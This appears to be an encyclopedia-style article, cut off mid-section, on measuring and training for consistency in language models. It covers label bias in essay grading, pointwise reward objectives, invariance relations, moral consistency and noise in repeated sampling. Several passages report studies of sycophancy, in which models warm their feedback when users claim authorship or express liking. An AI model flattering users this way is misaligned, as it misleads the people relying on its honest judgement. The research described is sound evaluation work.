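# Measuring and training for behavioural stability in language models

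## What behavioural stability means

Behavioural stability is the degree to which a language model's responses to related inputs are related to each other as they should be. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to a text prompt. A stable model gives answers that agree when the same question is worded in two ways. If it is asked whether a claim is true and then whether the claim's negation is true, it answers yes to one and no to the other. Researchers mostly call this property consistency. Stability is a property of a set of responses, so someone who reads them one at a time will usually not notice when it is missing.

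In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to mark the writing quality of four documents he had written, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model marked each document 152 times under each of six filenames. The text stayed the same, but the filename was either just "Document" or also said that the document came from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. On a passage from a popular book, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average mark moved by up to 0.85 points with the filename, about 44% of the gap between its averages for the best and worst of the four documents. A single mark would not reveal this shift, because 4.5 and 5.3 are both defensible marks for a middling piece of prose.

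Most of the average shifts were far smaller, around 0.1 to 0.2 points, but an average can combine larger shifts in opposite directions. Gemini 4 Argon marked "Chen" only 0.05 below "Sergey" overall, but 0.24 above on an exam answer and 0.35 below on the book passage. The test used only four documents, though a follow-up with 90 model-written texts also found label effects. Popov also had to pass the filename as text inside the prompt, and the effect changed in a small check with uploaded files, so the sizes may not carry over to other set-ups. An earlier and much larger study found a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 assessments from four models and found close agreement when the source was hidden, but that agreement broke down when they named one.

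A model is sycophantic when it shifts its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, even though that is irrelevant to the task. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, then asked again after adding that the user had or had not written the piece, or liked or disliked it. GPT-4, one of the five, judged whether the new comments were warmer than the originals. They were often warmer when the user claimed to have written or to like the piece, and cooler when the user expressed dislike. Those assistants are long superseded, but comparing replies to the same request with and without the cue is still the basic method.

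### Why ordinary training scores miss it

The usual training methods also score replies one at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the replies they want and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between replies, and developers train a preference model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the same choices without a preference model, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

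Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the reinforcement-learning version as

$$\max_\theta \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\text{REWARD}(x,\hat y)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $\hat y$ a reply that the model samples for it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. Every term of the sum contains one prompt and one reply. No term contains two prompts, so a model that marks the same essay 4.5 and 5.3 loses nothing if the reward accepts either mark. An objective of this kind is pointwise: it judges each response without looking at responses to other inputs. Preference optimisation might look like an exception, since it compares two replies, but both answer the same prompt.

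A pointwise score can also reward unstable behaviour. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. No single feature, however, changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A rater who reads only the conversation containing "I wrote this" cannot tell that the praise would vanish without those words. Pres and colleagues want developers to train directly on relations between answers, but they accept that pointwise training can produce a stable model if the data are regular and broad enough and the model is flexible enough.

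### A score for pairs of answers

The formal object that Pres and colleagues propose is simple. Let $R$ be a relation between inputs, such as "these two prompts ask the same thing", and $S$ a relation between outputs, such as "these two replies mean the same". Together they make a consistency relation: if $R$ holds of the inputs, $S$ must hold of the outputs. The score is

$$\phi(x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\right] - 1$$

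where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An if-then statement of this kind is false only when its first half is true and its second half false. So $\phi$ is −1 when the inputs are related and the outputs fail to match, and 0 in every other case, including all pairs of inputs to which the rule does not apply. Average $\phi$ over many related pairs, drop the minus sign, and the result is the share of pairs that break the rule. The definition extends to groups of any size.

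Much of the formula's appeal is that it doesn't refer to a correct answer. Software testers already had a version of this idea, called metamorphic testing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) point out in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that it replaces correctness labels with expected relationships between outputs.

An **invariance** is a consistency relation in which a change to the input should not change the answer, so $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $f$ is the model and $g$ is the change. For example, in a sycophancy test on a mathematical proof, prompt $x_1$ asks whether the proof is valid, and $x_2$ asks the same question but adds "I wrote it". $R$ holds because the prompts differ only in what they reveal about the user. If the model finds a gap in step three both times, $S$ holds and $\phi = 0$. If it finds the gap for $x_1$ but calls the proof valid for $x_2$, $\phi = -1$. If it calls the proof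 valid both times, $\phi$ is also 0, whether or not the proof has a gap.

An **equivariance** is a consistency relation under which changing the input should change the answer in a predictable way: $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $g'$ is the corresponding change to the output. Pres and colleagues imagine training a model to accept the sentence "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". Here $x_1$ is that sentence, $x_2$ is "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period", $R$ is "the inputs contradict each other" and $S$ is "the outputs contradict each other". Answering True for $x_1$ and False for $x_2$ gives 0. Answering True for both gives −1, which suggests that training taught the model the sentence but not its consequences.

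The example also shows that the rule can penalise correct answers. Two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, but they can both be false. These two are both false, because Japan has had several emperors since Meiji and his era was not feudal. A well-informed model would answer False twice, and the rule would give it −1. This problem does not arise in the paper's example, because training has already fixed the first answer at True. Using the rule generally would require either restricting $R$ to exact negations or weakening $S$ to "not both True".

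Chance also complicates $S$, because models usually sample their replies. In Popov's test, 95% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's marks for a given document and filename fell between 0.52 below the average and 0.72 above it. If $S$ required identical marks, two runs of the same prompt would often fail. For numerical answers, $S$ needs a tolerance, or the comparison has to use averages over many runs, as Popov's did.

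### How the definition changed

The narrow form of behavioural stability came first. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) defined consistency as the invariance of a model's behaviour under changes of input that preserve meaning. They worked with models that fill in blanks, and expected the same word after "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". Their definition is often more precise than those in later work. It requires only that answers not contradict each other, so a model can name a city as someone's birthplace in one wording and the city's country in another. It also covers only relations with one right answer per subject, because a model that names Albania as Greece's neighbour in one wording and Bulgaria in another has made no mistake. They measured factual correctness separately.

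A year later, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, said there was little consensus on the term and broadened it. They took "behavioural consistency" from psychology, where it means keeping to the same principles (they cite an online dictionary), and defined a model's consistency as its ability to make coherent decisions that do not contradict its belief. The "belief" is whatever the model treats as true, and the "principle" determines what counts as coherent. In terms of $R$ and $S$, the belief is the answer already given and the principle is the rule that links it to the next one. Consistency under rewording is then one case, alongside consistency under logical rules such as negation. Because they also included "factual consistency", whose principle is factual correctness, their definition brings accuracy back in. Their benchmark leaves factual consistency out because, they said,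 others had covered it well.

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that there was still no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Some researchers coined a definition to suit their experiment, while others used the word too broadly or never defined it, and some of the definitions contradict each other. The reviewers considered only behavioural consistency, which they divided into logical and informal groups. The informal group includes, for example, whether a model applies the same norm in similar situations. The definition by $R$ and $S$ covers both groups but leaves open which relations a model ought to respect.

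### Stability and accuracy

Suppose a tester asks a model which network first broadcast *Seinfeld*, using four different wordings. The four answers form six pairs ($n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ wordings). Elazar and colleagues measured consistency as the share of pairs that agree.

| Case | Answers to the four wordings | Right answers | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | NBC, NBC, NBC, NBC | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
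| Stable and wrong | ABC, ABC, ABC, ABC | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Unstable and sometimes right | NBC, ABC, NBC, CBS | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Unstable and wrong | ABC, CBS, Fox, CBS | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

If a model answers a question correctly under only some wordings, a test with a single wording will grade it as right or wrong depending on which wording the tester picked. A model can also easily be stable and wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, and it scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy.

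Accuracy and stability constrain each other when a question has one right answer. Two replies can then disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Jang and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no items and a reworked version of each. The model gets 80% right on both sets but contradicts itself on 40% of the items, because its errors fall on different ones. At 99% accuracy on both sets, it could contradict itself on at most 2%. A very accurate model is therefore nearly stable on these questions, but accuracy sets no such limit for essay marks or advice.

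Evidence on whether stability and reliability go together in recent models is mixed. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write something to a specification and then judge whether their own output met it. The models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after controlling for scores on standard medical questions. This evidence is limited because the pattern holds between models but disappears within each one, so it rests on effectively ten data points. It also shrinks substantially when one of the twelve tests is removed. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a tendency to answer yes would also raise the agreement score. The study supports the claim that a model can agree with itself and still be unreliable, but it gives no reason to think that stability causes errors.

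*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found the opposite association in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It compared repeated runs on identical inputs, and all four models it tested were right more often on questions where their runs followed similar steps. Easy questions explain part of this, since a model tends to get them right in the same way each time. Among questions of medium difficulty, all four models were still more accurate where their runs were similar, by 7 to 34 percentage points, but there were only 32 such questions.

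These results need not conflict, because repeating a task and judging one's own work are different relations. Calling a model stable therefore means little unless the relation is specified. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) show that stability can depend on the relation even within one kind of work. Across roughly 9,000 runs of six software-writing agents, some agents behaved alike on repeated attempts at one task but had no stable strategy across tasks. Agents with comparable success rates could also differ sharply in consistency.

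### Calibration and majority voting

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question is NBC. A model that answers NBC in half of its runs and states 50% confidence is unstable but perfectly calibrated on that question, while a model that answers ABC every time at 95% confidence is stable but badly calibrated. Pres and colleagues include calibration in their scheme as a form of agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. They ask the model for the probability of a correct answer, sample many answers, and compare the stated probability with the share that are correct. This requires checking the answers against an outside source of truth, which is not needed when comparing a model's answers to two wordings of a question.

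The term "self-consistency" is also confusing because it has several meanings. Pres and colleagues use it for the whole family of relations, and Mancoridis and Hitzig use it for agreement between a model's writing and its judging. It is best known as the name of a decoding method, published by Wang and colleagues in 2023, that samples several chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. Voting in this way often improves accuracy and makes the answer to any one prompt more stable, but it doesn't compare prompts and can make their answers disagree more often. Suppose a model with two possible answers is right in 60% of samples under one wording and in 40% under another. Single samples from the two wordings disagree 52% of the time. After a vote over many samples, the model is almost always right under the first wording and almost always wrong under the second,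 so the two answers disagree nearly every time.

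## Deciding what should stay the same and what may change

Before scoring a model's stability, a tester has to decide which changes to a prompt should leave the answer unchanged. The tester first lists the ways in which real prompts vary: wording, layout, language, the user's name, opinions, needs and occupation, and earlier conversation. The tester then marks each variation as irrelevant to the task, relevant to it, or disputed, and writes a consistency relation, which is a rule for how the answers to the original and changed prompts should compare. The rule is an invariance if the variation is irrelevant, meaning the answer should stay the same, and an equivariance if it is relevant, meaning the answer should change in a corresponding way. For a disputed variation, the tester writes down the part of the relation that everyone accepts and leaves the rest unscored.

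Marking which details are relevant is the hard step, and mistakes in either direction do harm. If a tester marks a relevant detail as irrelevant, a model trained on that rule learns to ignore a good reason for changing its answer. If the tester marks an irrelevant detail as relevant, the rule allows flattery or discrimination. Pres and colleagues say they are not aiming for perfect consistency, and they concede that nobody has yet worked out when enforcing consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid.

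### The same cue in different tasks

Whether a cue in a prompt should change a model's answer depends on the task. If a user asks for 17 × 24 and adds "I think it's 398", the answer is still 408. If a user asks for a chicken satay recipe and adds "I'm allergic to peanuts", the recipe has to change because the usual sauce contains peanuts. The kind of cue is not enough to decide whether it is relevant, since an allergy has no bearing on the multiplication, and a recipe should take account of a user's opinion that coriander tastes of soap.

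This matters for how testers write $R$. Pres and colleagues' sycophancy relation applies to prompts that are semantically equivalent but reveal different user preferences. That works for the sum, but it works for the recipe only if the tester has already decided that a request with "no coriander" is a different request. Calling two prompts "equivalent" therefore involves a judgement about relevance. Their bias relation is more explicit, because the tester swaps the user's background and keeps everything relevant to the task fixed.

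A user's opinion can also come with a reason. If the user writes "it's 398, because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58", the model should check the working and point out that 17 × 4 is 68. If the user has instead found a mistake in the model's working, the model should change its answer. Invariance to all objections would therefore be the wrong requirement. The answer may depend on the user's argument, but not on the mere fact that the user believes the conclusion.

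For a relevant cue, a relation that only requires the answer to change is too weak. A satay recipe that replaces rice with noodles has changed but still contains peanuts. The relation should require that the new recipe contain no peanuts and otherwise be the dish the user asked for. An invariance must similarly specify which part of the reply should stay the same. A model can kindly acknowledge the user's belief about the sum, as long as the number stays at 408.

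### Variation that users want

In some tasks, a model does badly if it gives the same reply every time. Novikova and colleagues note that lower consistency can produce more diverse and creative output, which helps with brainstorming, and that a model may vary because it is adapting to a user's needs. A tester can write relations for these cases too. If someone asks for a café name ten times, $S$ can require that every name fits the brief and that no two are the same. If someone asks for sonnets, $S$ can require fourteen lines and let everything else vary. When the model is marking other people's sonnets, the usual invariances apply.

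Novikova and colleagues also suggest that inconsistent output may lead users to think more critically and check the answers, which could be useful in education if the inconsistency is carefully calibrated. This seems a doubtful defence of instability. A student who asks once sees one answer and cannot tell that another student got a different one. A model that sets out two competing views in a single reply would prompt the same critical thinking and could do so every time.

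Personalisation requires distinguishing what users tell a model about their needs from what the model guesses from their identity. For these guesses, Pres and colleagues propose an $S$ under which replies "do not predictably differ" with the user's background. To check this, the tester has to collect many replies and test whether the background helps to predict them. The tester should do this for each kind of request as well as overall, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as some did in Popov's test.

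### Users with different values

Pluralistic alignment means trying to build AI systems that serve groups of users with different needs, goals and values. One version steers the model towards the values of whoever is using it. Pres and colleagues give a two-part relation for this version. Let $g$ be a user's group profile, which forms part of the prompt, and let $C_g$ be that group's principles.

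Within a group, $R$ holds when two prompts have the same profile. $S$ then requires the two replies to agree on task-relevant content and both to satisfy $C_g$. The accompanying text limits this to users who send the same request, but the formula for $R$ omits that condition. A tester who applied the formula literally would compare the replies to two vegetarians even if one had asked for a dinner recipe and the other had asked about taxes.

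Across groups, $R$ holds when the profiles $g$ and $g'$ differ. Writing $y \models C$ for "reply $y$ satisfies principles $C$", the requirement on the replies is

$$S_{\text{inter}} = (y \models C_g) \wedge (y' \models C_{g'}) \wedge \left[d = 1 \rightarrow (y \not\models C_{g'} \wedge y' \not\models C_g)\right]$$

where $d$ is 1 if the two sets of principles prescribe different behaviour for this kind of request, and 0 if they do not. Each user gets a reply that fits their own group's principles. Where the groups disagree, neither user gets a reply that also fits the other's.

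The last clause can fail a good reply. Suppose a vegetarian and a user who keeps halal both ask for a dinner recipe. Their principles differ, so $d$ is 1. If both get a lentil curry, both should be content, but the relation counts the curry as a failure because it satisfies both sets of principles. A tester could set $d$ to 1 only when no reply can satisfy both groups, but the clause would then be redundant, because any reply that satisfied one group would already fail the other. Pres and colleagues want the relation to help detect a model that has collapsed into an "average" policy, and the clause catches a vague reply that barely satisfies everyone's principles. Stricter principles in $C_g$ would also catch that reply, without penalising the curry.

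The relation also does little to ensure that different groups get the same information where they should. When $d$ is 0, it allows identical replies but doesn't require them. Both users should get the same answer about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, for example, and the tester needs a separate invariance to require that.

Pres and colleagues say that users should supply the profile themselves or consent to it when explicitly asked about their preferences, and that the model should not infer it from protected attributes. So a model has reason to change a recipe if the user says "I keep halal", but not because the user is named Yusuf.

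### Exceptions in moral advice

Many of the disputed variations involve moral questions. In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) argue against the common assumption that models should be morally consistent. Their co-authors include Itamar Pres, the lead author of the case for training on consistency. The group distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes justified and desirable. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, which holds by default but which a model may depart from when a recognisable moral or contextual reason justifies the departure and the model makes that reason transparent. They consider recent benchmarks misguided, and possibly counterproductive, for treating moral consistency as good without qualification.

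Published tests measure several different kinds of stability, and it is easy to construct exceptions to most of them. *SaGE* (2024), an early benchmark, compares answers to moral questions that mean the same but use different words. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ageing parent, two replies that lean different ways could both be reasonable, provided that neither presents the choice as obvious. Other researchers test whether a model applies the same norm in similar situations. But a parent may reasonably read a seven-year-old's messages and not a seventeen-year-old's, even though the situations are similar. Tests of whether a model keeps its position through a conversation have to allow it to change that position when the user makes a good argument.

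*VAL-Bench* (2025) measures whether models hold contradictory beliefs on questions of value, and treats avoiding such contradictions as a minimum requirement for value alignment. It allows that someone can believe democracy is better than monarchy in one context and worse in another, but the two beliefs contradict each other if both are about the United States today.

Exceptions are much harder to find for the order in which a question lists its options, since that order has no moral relevance. But a model whose answers don't depend on the order can still judge badly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels and to judge which of two arguments was better. The model became more decisive and less affected by the order of options, but sycophancy and sensitivity to reframing remained problems.

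#### Writing the exceptions into the rule

There is a good reply to Stenseke and colleagues: if an exception is justified, the tester can add it to the relation. Let $E$ be the circumstance that justifies different treatment. The rule $R \rightarrow S$ then becomes

$$(R \wedge \neg E) \rightarrow S$$

and the model loses nothing for departing from $S$ when $E$ holds. Suppose $R$ matches any two people who want to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch, and $S$ requires the same advice for both. One of them is tired and the other has a child in hospital. With "one case is an emergency and the other is not" as $E$, the rule no longer applies to this pair.

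Requiring a departure to be justified supports this reply. If a recognisable reason justifies treating two cases differently, the cases differ in a way that matters, and a well-written $R$ would not have matched them. On this view, the model was consistent and the benchmark's rule was too coarse.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' replies into modal logic, a logic of what must and what may be the case, and looks for contradictions. In one example, one reply made equitable distribution of resources a strict obligation, while another allowed that favouring high-traffic branches, at some cost to equal access, might be morally justifiable because of its benefits. The paper counts the pair as inconsistent, and notes that the models were adjusting to what the prompts implied about those benefits. If the benefits really differed between the prompts, a change of verdict may have been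 correct. The mistake would then be stating the obligation without exceptions, and "distribute equally unless the benefits of not doing so are large" would have removed the contradiction.

The reply works less well when nobody can list the exceptions in advance. Queloz (2025) starts from the hope, expressed by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, that truths form a connected web, so a model could work its way from patchy data to the whole. Queloz doubts that this holds for questions about what people ought to do. If he is right, no finite list of values for $E$ will cover open-ended moral advice. The tester could write "unless there is a good reason" as the exception, but whoever applies the rule would still have to decide what counts as a good reason, which is the original problem. It also isn't safe for the tester to add exceptions after reading the model's answers, because an ingenious tester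 could excuse almost any mismatch.

When a choice is evenly balanced, two people might describe the same dilemma about the job abroad and get opposite advice. No difference between their cases explains this, so the tester has no exception to write. The tester could weaken $S$ to "both replies are permissible", but someone would then have to decide which replies are permissible, and the score would need an outside standard after all.

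The transparency requirement, by contrast, can be expressed quite well as a relation. A user normally sees one reply and cannot tell that it departs from anything, but the reply can include the reason for its advice, such as the child being in hospital. A tester can then remove the hospital from the prompt and check that the advice changes. The tester has to check the advice itself, because a convincing reason may not be the real one. Pres and colleagues warn that people are particularly susceptible to plausible-sounding rationales.

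So the reply succeeds where the range of cases is narrow enough for someone to list the exceptions, as it is in many products. For general moral advice, Stenseke and colleagues have the stronger argument. A mismatch there is a good reason for a person to look at the model's two answers, but it does not show that the model made a mistake.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have to make the same decisions for their products. OpenAI publishes a formal framework for model behaviour, the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI says that the Spec is partly a description and partly a target, and not a claim that its models already behave this way. It covers conflicting instructions, the limits within which models operate, and default behaviour on matters such as honesty, factuality, personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

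A bound should stay the same whatever users and developers ask for, whereas a default, in the ordinary sense of the word, should stay the same only across prompts that contain no instruction to the contrary. If a user asks for a blunt tone, the tone should change but the bounds should not.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec, which covers both behaviour that should stay the same and behaviour that may change. The update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For a tester, this means that a mistaken belief in the question should not change the facts in the answer. The update also adds detail on appropriate relational interactions for teenagers, which makes the user's age a cue that may change the response. The concern with flattery dates back at least to February 2025, when OpenAI expanded the Spec and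 The Decoder reported that the company wanted future models to act more like a "firm sounding board" than a source of praise.

### A specification for a health assistant

Suppose a company's assistant answers health questions from the public. The starting prompt, from an adult who mentions nothing else, is "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache, and how much?" A tester might write the following relations for seven changes to this prompt.

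| Change to the prompt | Mark | What must stay the same | What must or may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang and spelling mistakes | Irrelevant | Advice, dose and warnings | Tone may change |
| The same question in Spanish | Irrelevant to the medicine | Advice, dose and warnings | Language must change; brand names may |
| "I'm sure it's harmless" | Irrelevant | Advice, dose and warnings | The reply may address the belief |
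| The user signs as Amina instead of Emily | Irrelevant | Everything of substance | Only the name in the greeting |
| "I take warfarin" (a drug that slows blood clotting) | Relevant | Tone and level of detail | The reply must warn of bleeding and advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees |
| "It's for my six-year-old" | Relevant | The general facts about ibuprofen | The dose must suit a child of that age and weight |
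| "I'm a nurse" | Disputed | Dose limits and the list of people who should avoid the drug | Vocabulary may become technical; the rest is open |

The table includes a Spanish row because models have failed this check before. Novikova and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found discrepancies in models' medical advice between languages. The models in that study are old, but the check takes little enough effort to be worth keeping.

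Reasonable raters would disagree about the nurse. One might argue that anybody can type "I'm a nurse", so the claim doesn't justify discussing prescription-strength doses or leaving out advice to see a doctor if the headaches persist. Another might answer that a real nurse gains nothing from basic warnings, and that treating every user as a possible liar makes the assistant worse for most of them. Both can accept that the dose limits stay the same and that the language may become more technical. The tester scores those parts, and the company sets policy on the rest. The tester can find such rows by having several people mark the list separately, before they see any replies, and looking for disagreements.

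The relevant rows also prevent an assistant from passing by giving the same answer to everything. An assistant that answered every question with "ask a pharmacist" would satisfy the rows for slang, opinion and name, so it would pass a specification made only of invariances. It would fail the warfarin row because it never mentions bleeding.

A single message can also combine cues, as in "I take warfarin, but my doctor says ibuprofen is fine". The user's confidence is irrelevant, but a doctor's judgement is a reason to change the reply, even if the assistant can't verify it. One workable relation is that the reply must still mention the bleeding risk but may defer to the doctor on whether to take ibuprofen. Raters might well disagree about this case too.

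The assistant could also ask whether the user takes any other medicines before it answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests everyday moral judgements by altering the dilemmas, and notes that models judge a dilemma as presented and cannot probe for missing context. An assistant built to ask questions would avoid some of that problem, but if one wording of the ibuprofen question gets a dose and another gets a question back, the specification has to state whether those replies match.

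## Measuring stability under rewording, reformatting and repeated sampling

Once a tester has decided that rewording a question should leave the answer unchanged, checking whether it does takes seven steps:

1. Choose the items, which are the questions or tasks to test.
2. Write several variants of each item.
3. Check that every variant still asks the same thing.
4. Run each variant several times.
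5. Group the answers that mean the same.
6. Turn the groups into a score.
7. Put an interval around the score by resampling whole items.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, complain that most evaluators run a prompt once and treat the output as the model's behaviour under that prompt. If two wordings then get different answers, the evaluator can't tell whether the wording mattered, because the first wording might have produced both answers if run twice. The evaluator should therefore first measure the noise floor, which is the disagreement among repeated runs of the identical prompt.

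### The noise floor

Most of the noise is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software then picks a token at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at $T=1$ and 88% of the time at $T=0.5$. At temperature zero it always takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

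Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less stable than it is, because the software then picks tokens that the model would not normally produce. Testing only at temperature zero can make a model look more stable than it is if the product runs at a higher temperature. Haase and colleagues left every model at its provider's default settings, partly because users get those settings.

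Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the noise. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding is only part of the cause, because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The calculation may give identical results each time for a given batch, but the user can't control which other requests are in it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since the seed controls only the sampling.

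Engineers can remove this source of noise by using replacement routines whose results don't depend on batch size, such as those the company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these routines produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but reduced the number of requests handled per second by about 61.5%. Most testers use a commercial service and cannot make this change, so they have to measure the noise instead. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the rounding differences shift the token probabilities, so they may also matter above temperature zero.

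Differences between identical runs can be large enough to hide a small effect of wording. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They ran one policy twice from the same 500 starting positions in a simulator. The policy used no random sampling, but in 4% of cases the robot succeeded in one run and failed in the other. When they accidentally repeated baseline runs, the overall success rate changed by 0.8 percentage points for one policy and 2.0 for another.

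Haase and colleagues measured the noise in a creative task by asking 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Repeated sampling accounted for about 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in how many ideas the model gave. The noise floor therefore depends on which feature of the output the tester scores, and it has to be measured separately for each score. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Half of the prompts added something substantial, such as an example answer or an instruction to be a highly creative person, so the 36% is not an estimate of the effect of rewording.

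*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that testers could copy. Its researchers ran each survey question with 10 random seeds under one wording, then at temperature zero under 30 wordings, and compared the two standard deviations. The comparison is slightly uneven, because temperature zero removes most of the sampling noise from only the rewording runs. When refusals left fewer than two valid answers, the researchers recorded the noise as undefined. Recording it as zero would have made constant refusal look like perfect stability.

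### Writing the variants

People can write the variants by hand, a program can generate them by rule, or another model can paraphrase the original. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, their 2021 collection of fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns, by hand. They started with one pattern for each relation, such as where a person was born, then added correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection, searched Wikipedia for other phrasings, and wrote more themselves. Two other experts corrected the list and removed any pattern they couldn't agree on.

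Rules work well for varying layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar for prompts made of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". The grammar changes the capitalisation of the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, but never the words. A tester can therefore be confident that all the formats mean the same thing without checking each one.

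Model-written paraphrases are easy to produce and can cover a wide range of styles. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each instruction in five ways, for example by replacing words with synonyms or by switching to a legal, academic or casual tone. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses 26 linguistic types of change across 120 tasks, so a tester can find out which kind of rewording causes problems. However, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest in *Brittlebench* (2026) that a model may make questions easier to answer by standardising their language. Real users' questions contain typos and other noise, so the team also used mechanical edits to misspell and split words and to insert stray spaces and quotation marks. Li and colleagues, who used only model-written English paraphrases, say that phrasings written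 by people would be a stronger test.

Whatever the method, the tester should change only the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what to hold constant: the task or marking scheme, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. If one variant adds "think step by step", any change in the answer may come from the extra reasoning.

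### Checking that the variants ask the same thing

A paraphrase that changes the meaning of a question can make a stable model look unstable. "When did the shop open?" could refer to a year or a time of day, but a paraphraser might turn it into "What time did the shop open?". A model that answers "1987" to the first and "nine o'clock" to the second has made no mistake, but the test would count the answers as inconsistent.

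Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, started with 8,956 machine-written paraphrases of 817 questions. They ranked these with a model trained to recognise paraphrases, kept at most six per question, and then removed bad ones by hand, which left 3,962.

More recently, researchers have often left this check to a language model, called a judge model. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the variants they checked preserved all crucial information. A judge model did most of that checking, and three experts labelled a sample of the riskiest kinds of variant. In the robot study, however, a judge model approved all 240 paraphrases, but one author then reviewed them and decided that 78 (32%) changed the task.

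The two studies used different standards. Romanou and colleagues accepted a variant if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was missing. In the robot study, the author, who judged the paraphrases alone and knew the study's hypotheses, asked whether the task was equivalent. Removing the rejected paraphrases did not move any of the robot results outside their original intervals, so bad paraphrases don't explain the losses reported there. But a judge model's approval is not enough by itself. A tester should have at least two people check a sample without seeing the answers, and should report the score both with and without the variants those people reject.

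### Scoring agreement

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, illustrate their method with the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?". Imagine that five runs give these answers:

- "They pass through your digestive system."
- "Nothing, they come out whole."
- "Your body passes them undigested."
- "You get a stomach ache."
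- "A watermelon grows in your stomach."

Exact-match agreement is the share of pairs whose text is identical. The five answers here form ten pairs, none of which match, so the score is 0, even though the first three answers mean much the same thing. Pairwise semantic agreement is the share of pairs that match in meaning. By meaning, the answers fall into groups of 3, 1 and 1. Only the group of three contains any pairs, and it contains three, so the score is 3/10.

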